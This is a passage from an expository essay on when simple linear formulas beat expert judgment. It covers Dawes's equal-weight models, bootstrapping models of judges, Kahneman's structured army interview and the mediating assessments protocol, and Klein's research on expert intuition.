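Poor weights harm a sum much less than wrong signs do. If two predictors X and Y are uncorrelated and equally useful, X − Y has no correlation with X + Y, so one wrong sign removes all the predictive value. Someone therefore has to know whether a higher score on each predictor means a higher or lower outcome, and that direction has to hold whatever the other scores are. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, gives the example of a psychiatric questionnaire. Psychosis is more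 likely the higher a patient scores for schizophrenia and paranoia, and the lower for depression, whatever the rest of the profile looks like. If a middling score is best, one can usually recode the predictor so that the best value is highest.

When this condition holds, a sum comes close even to rules that don't simply add the variables. In the ellipse task, the experimenters multiplied the three dimensions in pairs and added the products, and a plain sum of the dimensions still correlated .97 with the result. Measurement error also helps. Dawes and a colleague simulated a rule that counted a case as a success only if it passed a threshold on both of two variables. The more error they added to the measurements, the closer the best dividing line came to the straight line that a weighted sum gives. But a sum always lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. If one failing should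 rule a candidate out, as when a hotel supervisor steals from the till, the employer needs a separate rule for it.

The predictors must also be on comparable scales. Dawes describes one applicant to graduate school with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another with 680 and 3.7. If we added the raw numbers, the test would determine the ranking, because test scores differ by tens of points and grade averages by tenths of a point. Suppose the standard deviations among applicants are 70 points on the test and 0.3 points in grade average. The first applicant is 1.0 standard deviations ahead on the test and 1.3 behind on grades, so the second ranks slightly higher when we add the standardized scores.

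Weights matter more when predictors are negatively correlated. If X and Y correlate −.50, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate only .50. Negative correlations can easily arise among people whom an institution has already selected. A school that admits someone with poor grades usually does so because of a high test score, so grades and test scores tend to be negatively correlated among its students even if they rise together among applicants.

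Finally, the new cases have to resemble the old ones. Equal weights avoid overfitting, but the averages and standard deviations used to standardize the predictors still come from a particular group of people. If grades bunch up near the maximum and the school keeps dividing by the old standard deviation, grades will have little influence on the total. A predictor can also stop predicting the outcome, for instance once applicants learn to rehearse for it.

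### How a model of a judge can beat the judge

In 1923 Henry A. Wallace proposed using a linear model to analyse what corn judges had in mind when they graded corn. Psychologists have since built such models for many kinds of judges. They collect a person's verdicts on a series of cases, fit a regression that predicts the verdicts from the evidence, and use the equation in place of the person. They call this bootstrapping, but it is unrelated to the statistical method of the same name.

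The equation has no information about outcomes beyond what went into the judge's verdicts, yet it usually predicts outcomes better than the judge does. In the study of grades, it did better than the student it was modeled on in all 80 cases at Illinois and 40 of the 41 at Oregon. It also did better than 26 of the 29 clinicians.

The lens model equation from the previous section shows how this can happen. The model applies the judge's usual weights to every case, so *R*ₛ, the term for consistency, becomes 1. This leaves *G* × *R*ₑ, the quality of those weights times the best validity that a weighted sum can reach. For the expert in the earlier example, whose own validity was .28, the model's validity is .9 × .44, or .40. Dawes lists headaches, boredom, and whether the last few applications were strong among the influences that the model removes.

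The model also leaves out the judge's valid exceptions, which the equation represents by *C*. In this example, the expert would do better than the model only if *C* were above .19. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) gives the average *C* in earlier research as .08.

Dawes at first took this as evidence that the experts had sound principles but applied them badly. Then he wondered whether the weights had to come from an expert, and had a research assistant try random ones. "I was wrong," he wrote in the 1972 paper. In three of the five data sets, random weights did better on average than the judges' weights, and for the psychiatric patients the two differed by only .01. The judges' weights were clearly better only in the ellipse task, where people saw the right answer after every trial. In the other data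 sets, the judges seem to have contributed little more than the direction of each predictor.

The best-known exception is a 1976 study by Robert Libby, which Dawes describes. Libby asked 43 loan officers to look at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and say which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the models of the officers classified 72% correctly. The difference was small but statistically significant, and 77% of the officers did better than their own models. Libby thought the officers might simply be very good at a task with a clear outcome.

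Lewis Goldberg then noticed that many of the ratios had highly skewed distributions, with a few firms far out at one end. A linear model's prediction changes in proportion to each ratio, but a banker presumably doesn't think a firm ten times safer because one ratio is ten times larger. Goldberg rescaled the ratios and refitted the models, and 72% of them were then more accurate than the officers they modeled. This result calls for some caution because he made the change after seeing Libby's result, but the rescaling didn't use any information about which firms had failed. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, which was better than either the officers or their models.

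Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled 35 studies covering 52 tasks. They left out studies in which judges received feedback, so their results don't apply to experts who can learn from each case. On average, the model's validity was .07 higher than the judge's. They report that the model was more accurate on 42 tasks, but the differences they list for individual tasks are positive for 35, zero for 6 and negative for 11.

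The average gain was .12 for novices and .03 for experts. The confidence interval for experts ran from −.07 to .10, so these figures don't establish that a model of an expert usually beats the expert. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for measurement error and similar problems in 31 of the studies, the overall gain rose to .23 and was larger for experts than for novices, so the comparison between the two groups depends on the method. The corrected figure estimates the gain with ideal measurements, and someone who replaced a judge with a model in practice should expect a gain closer to .07.

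The 52 tasks include Einhorn's Hodgkin's disease data, where models of three pathologists predicted survival no better than the pathologists did. Applying weights consistently does little to improve predictions if the weights have almost nothing to do with the outcome.

### Random weights against assessors

*Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) tried to separate the value of consistency from the value of good weights. It used a consulting firm's records on 847 candidates for management posts, in three sets, one for a financial company and two for a food retailer. The firm's psychologists rated each candidate on seven aspects, including communication, leadership and motivation, and then formed an overall rating in their heads. The outcome was the supervisor's later rating of the candidate's performance.

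A computer then combined the same seven ratings with random positive weights in two ways. In the consistent version it used one set of weights for every candidate, and in the inconsistent version it drew a new set for each. Yu and Kuncel repeated both 10,000 times.

| Sample | Psychologists | Random, consistent | Random, inconsistent | Equal weights | Fitted, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
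| Financial company (231) | .17 | .18 | .09 | .19 | .25 |
| Food retailer, first (195) | .16 | .34 | .16 | .33 | .40 |
| Food retailer, second (421) | .13 | .24 | .12 | .22 | .30 |

Drawing new weights for each candidate cut the average validity by half or slightly more. At the food retailer, the psychologists predicted about as well as these changing weights, and all 10,000 consistent sets of weights beat the psychologists in both samples. At the financial company, the psychologists did nearly as well as the consistent weights, which beat them in 77% of the draws. The fitted weights look best throughout, but Yu and Kuncel tested them on the same people used to fit them, which inflates their apparent validity.

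The retailer's assessors may each have weighted information consistently, even though their pooled figures look almost random. More than twenty psychologists contributed to each sample, and each assessed too few candidates for separate estimates. Two assessors who each stuck firmly to different priorities would therefore look inconsistent when pooled. The harm to the employer is the same in either case, and a common rule would correct it.

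The gain from .16 to .33 in the retailer's first sample is evidence that adding up component ratings predicts better than an overall judgment based on them, but it is not evidence that the raters were unaffected by a candidate's charm.

### The Denver police bullets

Dawes's last example is a public dispute in which decomposition served a different purpose. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets, which they said too often failed to stop a person from shooting back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which flattens on impact. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that it was an outlawed dum-dum bullet under another name and would cause far worse injuries. The city held hearings, and each side found ballistics experts to support its position.

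Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who studied the dispute and then intervened in it, thought everyone was arguing at once about what a police bullet should do, which is a policy question, and what a given bullet does to a body, which is a ballistics question. People arguing for or against a particular bullet had to answer both together, so politicians ended up judging ballistics without the expertise, and ballistics experts ended up making policy judgments without having been elected.

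Hammond and Adelman split the work between policymakers and ballistics experts. The policymakers named the three dimensions that mattered to them: the chance that someone hit in the torso could not return fire, the chance of serious injury, and the danger to bystanders. The experts rated the available bullets on each dimension but did not decide how much each dimension should count. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman proposed equal ones. The bullet with the best total stopped people more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to injure them seriously or endanger bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the chief's hollow-point. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

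Equal weighting in effect gave harm about twice the weight of stopping power, because it counted both serious injury and danger to bystanders, and the experts' ratings for the two were almost perfectly correlated. But a poor choice of weights could have only a limited effect. Dawes notes that all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet on both stopping power and harm, so any sensible weighting would have chosen one of those eight.

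We can't tell from the Denver case whether decomposed judgment generally predicts better or resists persuasion, because nobody ran a comparison group or varied how persuasively each side argued, and Dawes gives no figures on later shootings. But the case does show how separate ratings can change what people are arguing about. Both sides had assumed that a bullet with more stopping power must also do more harm. According to the ratings, stopping power depends largely on the width of the entry wound, and harm on how deeply the bullet penetrates, so the city could have a bullet that stopped attackers better and did less harm.

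## The case for structure first and intuition last

The Denver city council accepted the bullet with the best total. Under the mediating assessments protocol (MAP) of Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, the council would have compared the separate ratings, debated each bullet as a whole, and then chosen one. Kahneman, a psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, shared Meehl's distrust of quick expert judgment. But he thought an expert's overall view was worth having if it came late enough, and MAP applies that idea to boards and investment committees.

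### Why the overall verdict should wait

Impressions form early and change slowly. Lovallo adds that they are usually simpler and more coherent than the person or project they describe, and that they lead people to give facts the wrong weight. For example, an interviewer may see great leadership in a man because he is tall and has a deep voice. Managers make the same mistakes about projects. When they choose a site for a factory, they already have a picture of each country, and once they have a favourite they tend to exaggerate its benefits and underestimate its costs. Working as a team can make this worse.

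In *Deciding, Fast and Slow*, a podcast interview from the Alliance for Decision Education, Kahneman said that interviewers tend to spend most of the conversation justifying their first impression, so they learn very little more from it. If they wait to form an overall view, they will have gathered much more information by then, in pieces that are as independent of one another as possible.

Kahneman thought that people often reach a conclusion first and then look for reasons, and that component ratings made after the conclusion are useless. Suppose the hotel manager decides on Berg within five minutes and fills in the five boxes at the end of the interview. Her scores will mostly repeat her earlier decision, even though the table will look like a decomposed judgment.

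An experiment could directly test whether judges do better when they give their overall verdict after rating the components. All the judges would get the same evidence and rating form, but half of them, chosen at random, would give the verdict first. The best-known evidence for delaying the verdict comes from an army interview in which several other things changed at the same time.

### The army interview

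In the mid-1950s, interviewers in the Israeli army gave each recruit one overall score based on their impression from a conversation. These scores predicted later success poorly, and the army asked Kahneman to design a new interview for combat soldiers. He was a lieutenant with a year in the infantry and a degree in psychology and mathematics, and he had just read Meehl's book. His psychology branch had no psychologists and was run by a chemist. Kahneman dated the assignment to 1955, while Lovallo dates the interview to 1956.

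Kahneman chose six traits: sense of duty, sociability, energy, punctuality, independent thought, and what people then called "masculine pride". According to *Effective Interviewing* (2024), a set of notes on his account, interviewers covered the traits in a fixed order, asked factual questions about the recruit's life before enlistment, and scored each trait on a five-point scale before moving to the next. Kahneman told them that their job was to measure reliably, and he relied on his own choice of traits and questions to make the scores valid.

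Accounts differ on how tightly Kahneman controlled the interviewers' conversations with recruits. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Daniel Kahneman*, he insisted that interviewers ask only what he specified. In the Alliance for Decision Education interview, he said interviewers were supposed to converse, not read the questions aloud. A looser conversation would have given a likeable recruit more chances to win the interviewer over.

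The interviewers were bright young people whom the army had trained to use their intuition, and they nearly mutinied. "You are turning us into robots," one told Kahneman. As a compromise, he asked them to complete the six ratings his way, then close their eyes and rate how good a soldier the recruit would be.

Performance reports came in a few months later. The average of the six ratings predicted performance better than the old interview had. To Kahneman's surprise, the closed-eyes rating was just as valid as the average and added information to it, so the army's final score used both. *Effective Interviewing* describes the change as going from useless to "moderately useful".

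None of these accounts gives the number of recruits or any correlations, and all of them originate with Kahneman himself. The comparison with the old interview also doesn't show which change improved the predictions, because the new interviewers asked about different things, asked for facts, scored traits separately and gave their overall view last. The comparison between the average and the closed-eyes rating is better controlled, because both came from the same interviewer rating the same recruit. But an interviewer who has just written down six scores may more or less average them when he closes his eyes. His rating would then be about as valid as the average even if his intuition contributed little.

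Dover (2002), in *The Characterization and Prediction of Soldier Performance*, analysed Israeli army records that included scores from a later version of the structured interview, which covered four dimensions instead of Kahneman's six traits. Among about 2,400 soldiers in non-combat jobs, the interview score correlated .42 with rank at the end of service and −.34 with the number of disciplinary violations, such as desertion. A cognitive ability test did somewhat worse, with correlations of .34 and −.26. A correlation of .42 means that, in a random pair of soldiers, the one with the higher interview score reached the higher rank about 64% of the time.

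The figure for rank may overstate how well the interview predicted rank, because the interview score was part of a composite that the army used to select and place soldiers. If the composite also influenced promotions, the score helped produce the outcome it was predicting. Commanders' ratings of who was a "good soldier" correlated only .20 with the interview score.

Dover found that the interview predicted commanders' ratings of combat soldiers' routine service better than the cognitive test did. All the selection scores were worse at predicting performance in actual fighting, for which the cognitive test was generally the best predictor. This is a significant weakness of the interview, because Kahneman built it to find good combat soldiers, though Dover's soldiers served decades later and went through a changed version.

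Tubiana and Ben-Shakhar (1982), in *An Objective Group Questionnaire as a Substitute for a Personal Interview*, compared the army's interview with a written questionnaire meant to cover the same personality factors. The two predicted recruits' performance in basic training, as judged by commanders and fellow soldiers, about equally well, and Tubiana and Ben-Shakhar recommended the questionnaire because it was cheaper. If the interviewers' final intuition had added much, we would expect a questionnaire without it to do worse. This is only indirect evidence against the closed-eyes rating, because the questionnaire may have had other strengths that made up for the lack of intuition. Dover's figures don't help here, because he did not separate the interviewers' trait ratings from any overall rating.

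### One acquisition, step by step

In *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, an extract from their book *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein say that a primary objective of MAP is to reduce noise, meaning chance variation among judgments that ought to be identical. This objective is closest to the claim that decomposition makes raters agree more, although the three also expect better decisions.

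Suppose a hotel group is considering buying Larkfield, a chain of nine hotels. Usually, a deal team investigates and writes a report, the directors discuss it, and they vote. Lovallo thinks this process looks thorough but works like an unstructured interview, because each director's view of the whole deal forms gradually as the discussion moves from topic to topic.

Under MAP, the group chooses the aspects it will rate before anyone studies the evidence. It settles on revenue gains, cost savings, hidden liabilities, Larkfield's management team, and how well the two companies' staff would work together. Choosing early matters because topics tend to shift as a deal gathers momentum. Lovallo describes how serious problems can end up in an appendix while the target's most attractive features become more prominent. With the list already set, the board will have to discuss staff even if that chapter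 is awkward.

The deal team then investigates as it normally would, but ends each chapter by rating how strongly the evidence in it supports or counts against the deal, leaving aside how important the topic is. Ideally, the people who rate one aspect don't know how the others are turning out. An analyst checking Larkfield's roofs and pension debts doesn't need to see the revenue forecast, and if he hasn't seen it, it can't lead him to underestimate the cost of repairing a leaking roof.

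The ratings should be comparative where possible. Kahneman and colleagues recommend taking an outside view, treating the case as one of a class of similar cases. If the deal team expects large savings from joint purchasing, it should look up how much other buyers of hotel chains actually saved. For recurring decisions, they recommend ranking cases against one another. Lovallo describes a venture capital firm, which he calls VC Co., that keeps a list of dozens of founders its staff have met. Committee members rate a new founder's technical skill by asking whether she belongs with the best five or six on the list or with those in the second quarter, rather than by giving her an A or a B. Members who have met the same founder, say Anna, are unlikely to disagree much about what "as good as Anna" means.

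The directors also write down their own rating of each aspect before they discuss it. "Otherwise the first person who talks has too much influence," Kahneman says in UBS's *Daniel Kahneman*, a profile of him. The directors then discuss the chapter and either keep the deal team's rating or change it. They make no general comments about the purchase until they have finished every chapter, unless a discovery such as accounting fraud would end the deal anyway.

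At the end, the board sees a profile of the deal. In this fictional profile, each number is the deal's percentile among deals the group has considered before, and a higher number is a stronger argument for buying.

| Aspect | Deal team | Directors before discussion | Board after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue gains | 80 | 45 to 85 | 65 |
| Cost savings | 60 | 55 to 70 | 60 |
| Hidden liabilities | 40 | 35 to 45 | 40 |
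| Management team | 75 | 60 to 80 | 75 |
| Fit between the two staffs | 50 | 10 to 55 | 25 |

The directors disagreed most about the staff. The one who wrote 10 explained that Larkfield's hotel managers set their own prices, and that some would probably resign because the group sets prices centrally. She might not have said this if the chairman had opened the meeting by praising the deal.

Discussion does not always reduce disagreement. *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis* measured disagreement among experts who estimated disease risks for projects that move wildlife for conservation. The experts followed a related procedure in which they made estimates, discussed them and then revised them. Depending on the question, the average difference between experts ranged from 95% to 151%. Similar disagreement remained after discussion, and in some cases it grew, probably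 because the experts had different ideas about how the risks arise. A board that collects private ratings will therefore learn where its members disagree, but discussion may not resolve the disagreement.

Only now do the directors discuss the purchase as a whole, and then they vote.

### Why there are no fixed weights

The board's five ratings average 53, so an equal-weight rule would place Larkfield slightly above the middle of earlier deals. Lovallo advises against weighting the ratings explicitly. Executives reject weights because they make the decision mechanical, and weights leave no room for intuition about how the aspects affect one another. The revenue forecast for Larkfield assumes that the hotel managers will stay, while the poor fit between the staffs suggests that some will leave. A weighted sum counts the poor fit once, but a director can see that it also makes the revenue rating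 of 65 doubtful.

In the research on linear models, experts gained little on average by departing from a weighted sum, although the argument from interactions is reasonable for a particular deal. Most of that research concerns decisions people make many times, whereas a company may make only a few large acquisitions in a decade. The company can't fit weights to so few cases, but it could still use equal weights.

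The argument about executives is stronger, because a rule that no board will use can't improve decisions. *Using narratives and numbers in performance prediction*, by Niessen, Kausel and Neumann, reports a preregistered experiment on how people use information to predict performance. Participants found narrative information more informative than numbers and were more willing to use it. When they scored the numerical information themselves, they felt more autonomy and were more willing to use it. This suggests that directors may tolerate MAP's ratings better if they help produce them, though it doesn't show that they would refuse weights.

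Procurement rules require some organisations to use explicit weights. Ricky Morton, an adviser on large British government contracts, commented under Lovallo's article that he had used a similar approach for years under European rules of this kind. Political leaders and executives pushed back, he wrote, because they felt that the formula diminished their expertise, but he was convinced that the approach worked. His comment is one practitioner's testimony, but it shows that organisations can use explicit weights even when their leaders resist them.

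Because MAP leaves out weights, a director who wants to buy Larkfield can look at the finished profile and then decide that management matters most in the hotel business. The displayed ratings make this easier for colleagues to notice and challenge, but MAP doesn't prevent it. A board could reduce the risk by ranking the aspects by importance before it sees any ratings, which would still leave the final decision open.

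MAP does treat some aspects as more important than others, and Lovallo recommends assessing the make-or-break ones first. A company evaluating a new technology should ask whether the technology will work at all before considering cost or time to market. For Larkfield, the board might first ask whether the landlords will let a new owner take over the leases. If they won't, good scores on other aspects can't make the deal viable, and the deal team doesn't need to work them out. Starting with these aspects may do some harm, though, because a very good early answer to the most important question could bias the ratings that follow.

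### What the final verdict adds

The most disputed part of MAP is its last step, in which people combine their separate ratings in their heads instead of using a rule.

Ganzach, Kluger and Klayman (2000), in *Making decisions from an interview*, tested the two methods on a large database of structured interviews that included interviewers' ratings on separate dimensions, their global judgments, and a later outcome. Mechanically combining the ratings predicted the outcome better than the global judgments did, and using both predicted it best. The global judgments did worse relative to the ratings than in the army study, where the closed-eyes rating had predicted as well as the average. Both studies suggest that adding an overall judgment to the separate ratings can improve a prediction.

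A little algebra shows how much it might add. Let *r*₁ be the validity of the summed component ratings, *r*₂ the validity of the final verdict, and *q* the correlation between the two. The best weighted combination of them has a squared validity of

(*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2*q* *r*₁ *r*₂) / (1 − *q*²).

If the verdict were just the sum plus random error, *r*₂ would equal *q* × *r*₁. A higher *r*₂ means the verdict adds information that the sum lacks, even when the verdict predicts less well than the sum.

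If a sum has a validity of .40, a verdict has a validity of .36, and the two correlate .60, the best combination of them reaches .43. That means about one more correct choice in every hundred random pairs of candidates than the sum alone would give. If they correlate .80, which is plausible when one person produces both within an hour, the combination reaches only .41. With equal validities of .40, as in Kahneman's account of the army, and the same .80 correlation, it reaches .42. These illustrative figures show that the most accurate method can be only slightly more accurate than a plain sum.

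A gain of this kind may come from insight, as defenders of the final verdict believe, if the interviewer noticed something that none of the listed traits covered. It could also come from averaging, because the verdict is one more rating of the same person and its random error is partly independent of the error in the other ratings. Including it can then improve the prediction just as a second measurement would. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by asking for a second round of component ratings and checking whether it improves the prediction as much as the final verdict does.

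How an employer uses the intuitive verdict matters a great deal. Suppose the hotel manager scores Berg 15 and Dahl 18, then closes her eyes and gives Berg a 5 and Dahl a 3.

| Use of the final verdict | Berg | Dahl | Who gets the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 15 | 18 | Dahl |
| Added as a sixth score | 20 | 21 | Dahl |
| Averaged with the mean of the five scores | 4.0 | 3.3 | Berg |
| Allowed to override the scores | 5 | 3 | Berg |

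Counting the verdict as a sixth score narrows Dahl's lead. Making it half the total puts Berg ahead, because Berg leads by two points on the verdict and Dahl leads by only 0.6 on the mean of the five scores. An employer who wants to add the verdict should therefore fix its weight before the interviews and put the verdict and the mean score on a common scale.

If the manager may override the scores, they affect the decision only by influencing her thinking, and the validity of the procedure is the validity of her final verdict, *r*₂. In the example with validities of .40 and .36, she would do worse by overriding the sum than by following it, although her verdict would have helped as one more predictor. Ganzach and colleagues' finding that both together worked best therefore supports including the expert's verdict in a rule, which Meijer and colleagues call mechanical synthesis, but not letting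 the expert make the final decision. The evidence from the baseball experts who overruled their formula supports the same conclusion.

MAP leaves the final decision to the board. A board that wanted to follow the interview evidence more closely could have each director privately rate the whole deal after seeing the profile, then add the average of those ratings to the component ratings with a weight fixed in advance. Directors could still use their intuition, but they could no longer set the ratings aside, and Lovallo expects executives to resist that restriction. A board could also do better than a lone interviewer because some of its members' random errors cancel when they vote, and colleagues can point out bad arguments. Nobody knows whether these advantages make a board's final verdict better than the sum of its own ratings.

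A persuasive impression can also return most easily at the final verdict. Berg's charm may not have affected her score for handling cash, but the manager remembers it when she closes her eyes. That impression has limited influence as one score among six, but it can decide the outcome if the manager is allowed to override the scores.

### How far anyone has tested MAP

Lovallo supports MAP mainly with research on structured job interviews, which is a different setting, and with the experience of VC Co. The firm drew up a list of criteria, began rating each one separately in percentiles, and banned summaries of the case for investing until the committee had reviewed every rating. Its members said the new procedure saved time, and they cited several investments where they believed it had led to a distinctly better decision. Lovallo concedes that "quantitative effects will take years to assess".

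The members' impressions are weak evidence, since nobody knows what they would have decided under the old procedure. Even with good records, a firm would need a long time to find out whether MAP improved its decisions. Suppose MAP raised their validity from .28 to .40, as large a gap as Kuncel and colleagues found for job performance. A researcher would need about 850 decisions with known outcomes under each procedure to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of significance. A venture capital firm that makes twenty investments a year would need more than forty years under each procedure to make that many. It would also learn little about the start-ups it turned down.

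There appears to be no published controlled trial of MAP. Researchers could test some of its effects, such as whether it makes people agree more, much sooner than its effect on returns. They could give the same investment file to many committees, have half of them use MAP, and compare how much the verdicts vary within each half. VC Co. could not have learned this from its own meetings, because only one committee judged each start-up.

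Lovallo also claims that MAP limits the risk that "a compelling narrative will sway the board". This worry has some basis, because Niessen and colleagues found that people gave information somewhat more weight when they received it as a narrative than as numbers. MAP's ban on early summaries should postpone that influence, but the final debate covers the whole deal, and someone will probably tell a persuasive story about it then. Researchers could test this by measuring how much a more polished presentation of the same facts changes the final vote, with and without MAP.

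Companies that use MAP could help answer the question about the last step. Lovallo recommends the protocol for repeated decisions partly because the recorded ratings let a firm check later which assessments were misguided. If the firm also recorded each member's overall verdict before the vote, it could eventually check whether those verdicts predicted anything the component ratings did not.

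## The case for expert judgment of the whole

Defenders of holistic judgment think an experienced person sees things in a case that separate ratings leave out. The psychologist Gary Klein has spent much of his career studying experienced people at work. He belongs to a school called naturalistic decision making, whose members study experts through field observation and interviews and tend to distrust fixed rules for complicated situations.

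### Patterns that experts can't list

In the 1980s Klein and two colleagues studied how commanders of firefighting crews decide what to do when they have no time to compare options. The team expected each commander to weigh two options, but he usually thought of only one. According to Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the commander drew on patterns from earlier fires to find a plausible action, then imagined carrying it out. If he foresaw a problem, he adjusted the plan, and he turned to another only if he couldn't fix the first. Klein called this a recognition-primed decision.

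*Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) sketches a typical case. A commander sees no smoke at the front of a four-storey apartment building, but through a basement window he sees that the laundry chute is on fire. He sends his crew inside with hoses. They report that the fire is already above the second floor, and he then notices smoke coming from the eaves at the front. He concludes that the fire has climbed the chute and spread along the top corridor, so he calls for a second unit and tells his crew to stop fighting the fire and search for residents. He can infer this path from the smoke only because he has seen the fire in the chute. If he had scored each sign for seriousness and added up the scores, he would have known that the fire was bad but not where it was spreading.

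Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect a life-threatening infection before an infant's blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they did it. The researchers went through particular incidents with them and compiled a list of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme.

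The nurses evidently used cues they couldn't list, but the researchers were able to identify them, and a new nurse can now check for each sign separately. Kahneman and Klein give no figures for how often the nurses were right or raised false alarms, and report no comparison with a formula.

Both sides appeal to research on chess, in which masters seem to know 50,000 to 100,000 patterns by sight. Klein's school treats this as the model of skilled intuition. Dawes cites the same research as evidence that experts are good at noticing relevant information but poor at combining it, because a grand master considers no more moves than a lesser expert but knows which ones to look at. In his view, a nurse's sense that an infant looks ill is one more observation, which a hospital could enter in a formula along with the infant's temperature. Dawes and colleagues recommend combining impressions by formula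 in this way so that someone can check whether they predict anything. In Ganzach and colleagues' data, interviewers' global judgments did.

### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but after working together for several years, they found that they mostly agreed. They settled on two conditions, which Meijer and colleagues apply to hiring. The environment must offer cues that are reliably linked to later events, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

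A neonatal nurse meets both conditions. Infections have early signs, she sees many infants, and blood tests or obvious symptoms soon show whether she was right. A trader who picks individual stocks does not meet the first. If public information reliably showed that a share would rise, buyers would already have bid up its price. The trader gets feedback every day, but it doesn't improve his predictions because there is no reliable pattern to learn.

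Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease. Dawes gives the milder example of a waiter who neglects the customers he expects to tip badly and then gets bad tips. A hotel manager who gives her favourite new supervisor extra help may confirm her own judgment in the same way.

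The conditions apply to tasks, not to whole professions. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. In another scenario from Klein and colleagues, a banker has attacks of agonizing facial pain. A hospital physician suspects work stress, a dentist replaces two fillings, and a root canal doesn't help either. A neurologist then recognises a nerve disorder within five minutes. All of them are trained professionals, but only the neurologist knows the pattern. A hotel manager may see at a glance that a guest is about to complain and still be poor at predicting who will make a good supervisor. James Shanteau's 1992 review of expertise listed personnel selectors and college admissions officers among the professionals who perform poorly despite experience.

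Experts can't rely on how sure they feel. As a young officer, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and was convinced he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity, but he remained just as sure about each new candidate.

An expert who meets both conditions may still do worse than a formula. According to Kahneman and Klein, formulas have a clear advantage in irregular environments, where they apply weak cues consistently, and in extremely regular ones, where people make mistakes when their attention lapses. But a formula needs the right list of variables, a measurable outcome, enough similar cases, enough use to justify its cost, and conditions that won't soon change. A burning building meets few of these requirements, so the commander's judgment may be the best method available. It is harder to say how good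 that judgment is, because naturalistic researchers usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues. Reputation separates strong commanders from mediocre ones but doesn't show how either would compare with a fixed rule.

### The broken leg

Even a good formula can lack a fact that settles the case. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema on Friday, but he breaks his leg on Thursday. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. Psychologists call such exceptions broken-leg cases, after an example from Meehl. Bishop and Trout contend that experts would often do better to ignore most of the evidence and use a simple formula. A defender of expert judgment will reply that someone still has to watch for decisive facts the formula leaves out.

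Letting an expert overrule a formula in broken-leg cases, where she knows a decisive fact that the formula omits, helps only if she doesn't mistake too many ordinary cases for them. Suppose a formula gets 70 of every 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and two of its 30 errors are broken-leg cases. If the expert overrules it only in those two, the score rises to 72. If she also overrules it in eight ordinary cases that seem exceptional to her, she will on average reverse more right answers than wrong ones, and the score will fall to about 69. At this accuracy, correctly overruling the formula in one broken-leg case makes up for overruling it in only about two ordinary ones.

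Lewis Goldberg gave experts a simple rule for telling psychosis from neurosis in questionnaire profiles. The rule was about 70% accurate, and Dawes and colleagues report that the experts' judgments were less accurate than the rule. The baseball experts in the study by Arkes and his colleagues also did worse than the rule they were given. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried Goldberg's formula but dropped it because it made obvious errors. Any formula that is wrong 30 times in a hundred will be obviously wrong in some of those cases. The hospital should have checked whether its staff made fewer errors in total. Neither Dawes nor Goldberg knew of any judge who did better than the formula.

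Dawes once looked for exceptions that a formula would miss in his own department's admissions. A cut-off based on grades and test scores would have removed 55% of the applicants whom the committee went on to reject, and none whom it accepted. The next year he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cut-off, but he secretly passed on those below it who seemed to have some strength not reflected in their grades or scores. Nobody noticed, and nobody rated any of them highly enough to give them a chance of admission. For every such applicant, there was another above the cut-off with a comparable strength. The committee's ratings were the only test, so we don't know how the rejected applicants would have done as students.

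Dawes and colleagues admit that researchers have tested overrides in only a few contexts. They also quote a business study in which Blattberg and Hoch recommended relying half on a model and half on the manager, because managers had information the model lacked. Like the broken-leg argument, that advice values what the manager knows. But unlike an override, averaging limits the damage when the manager is wrong.

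### What a list of criteria leaves out

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that any preset criteria for essays, designs and other open-ended student work will omit relevant qualities. This differs from the broken-leg case, where a formula that otherwise works misses a rare fact. Essay rubrics commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but he collected more than 50 from published lists, and the collection was still incomplete. Some qualities have no settled name, and he thinks people can learn to recognise others only through experience. Teachers therefore see brilliant work that is not outstanding on every criterion, and work that does well on each criterion but is mediocre overall.

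Suppose the hotel asks applicants for a plan to reduce complaints from guests. One applicant shows from the records that most complaints are about slow check-in at night, when too few staff are on duty. She then proposes redecorating the lobby, with an attractive design and a careful budget. A manager who scored the diagnosis, the proposal, the budget and the writing separately could fairly give each a 4 or a 5, even though the plan would do nothing about the complaints.

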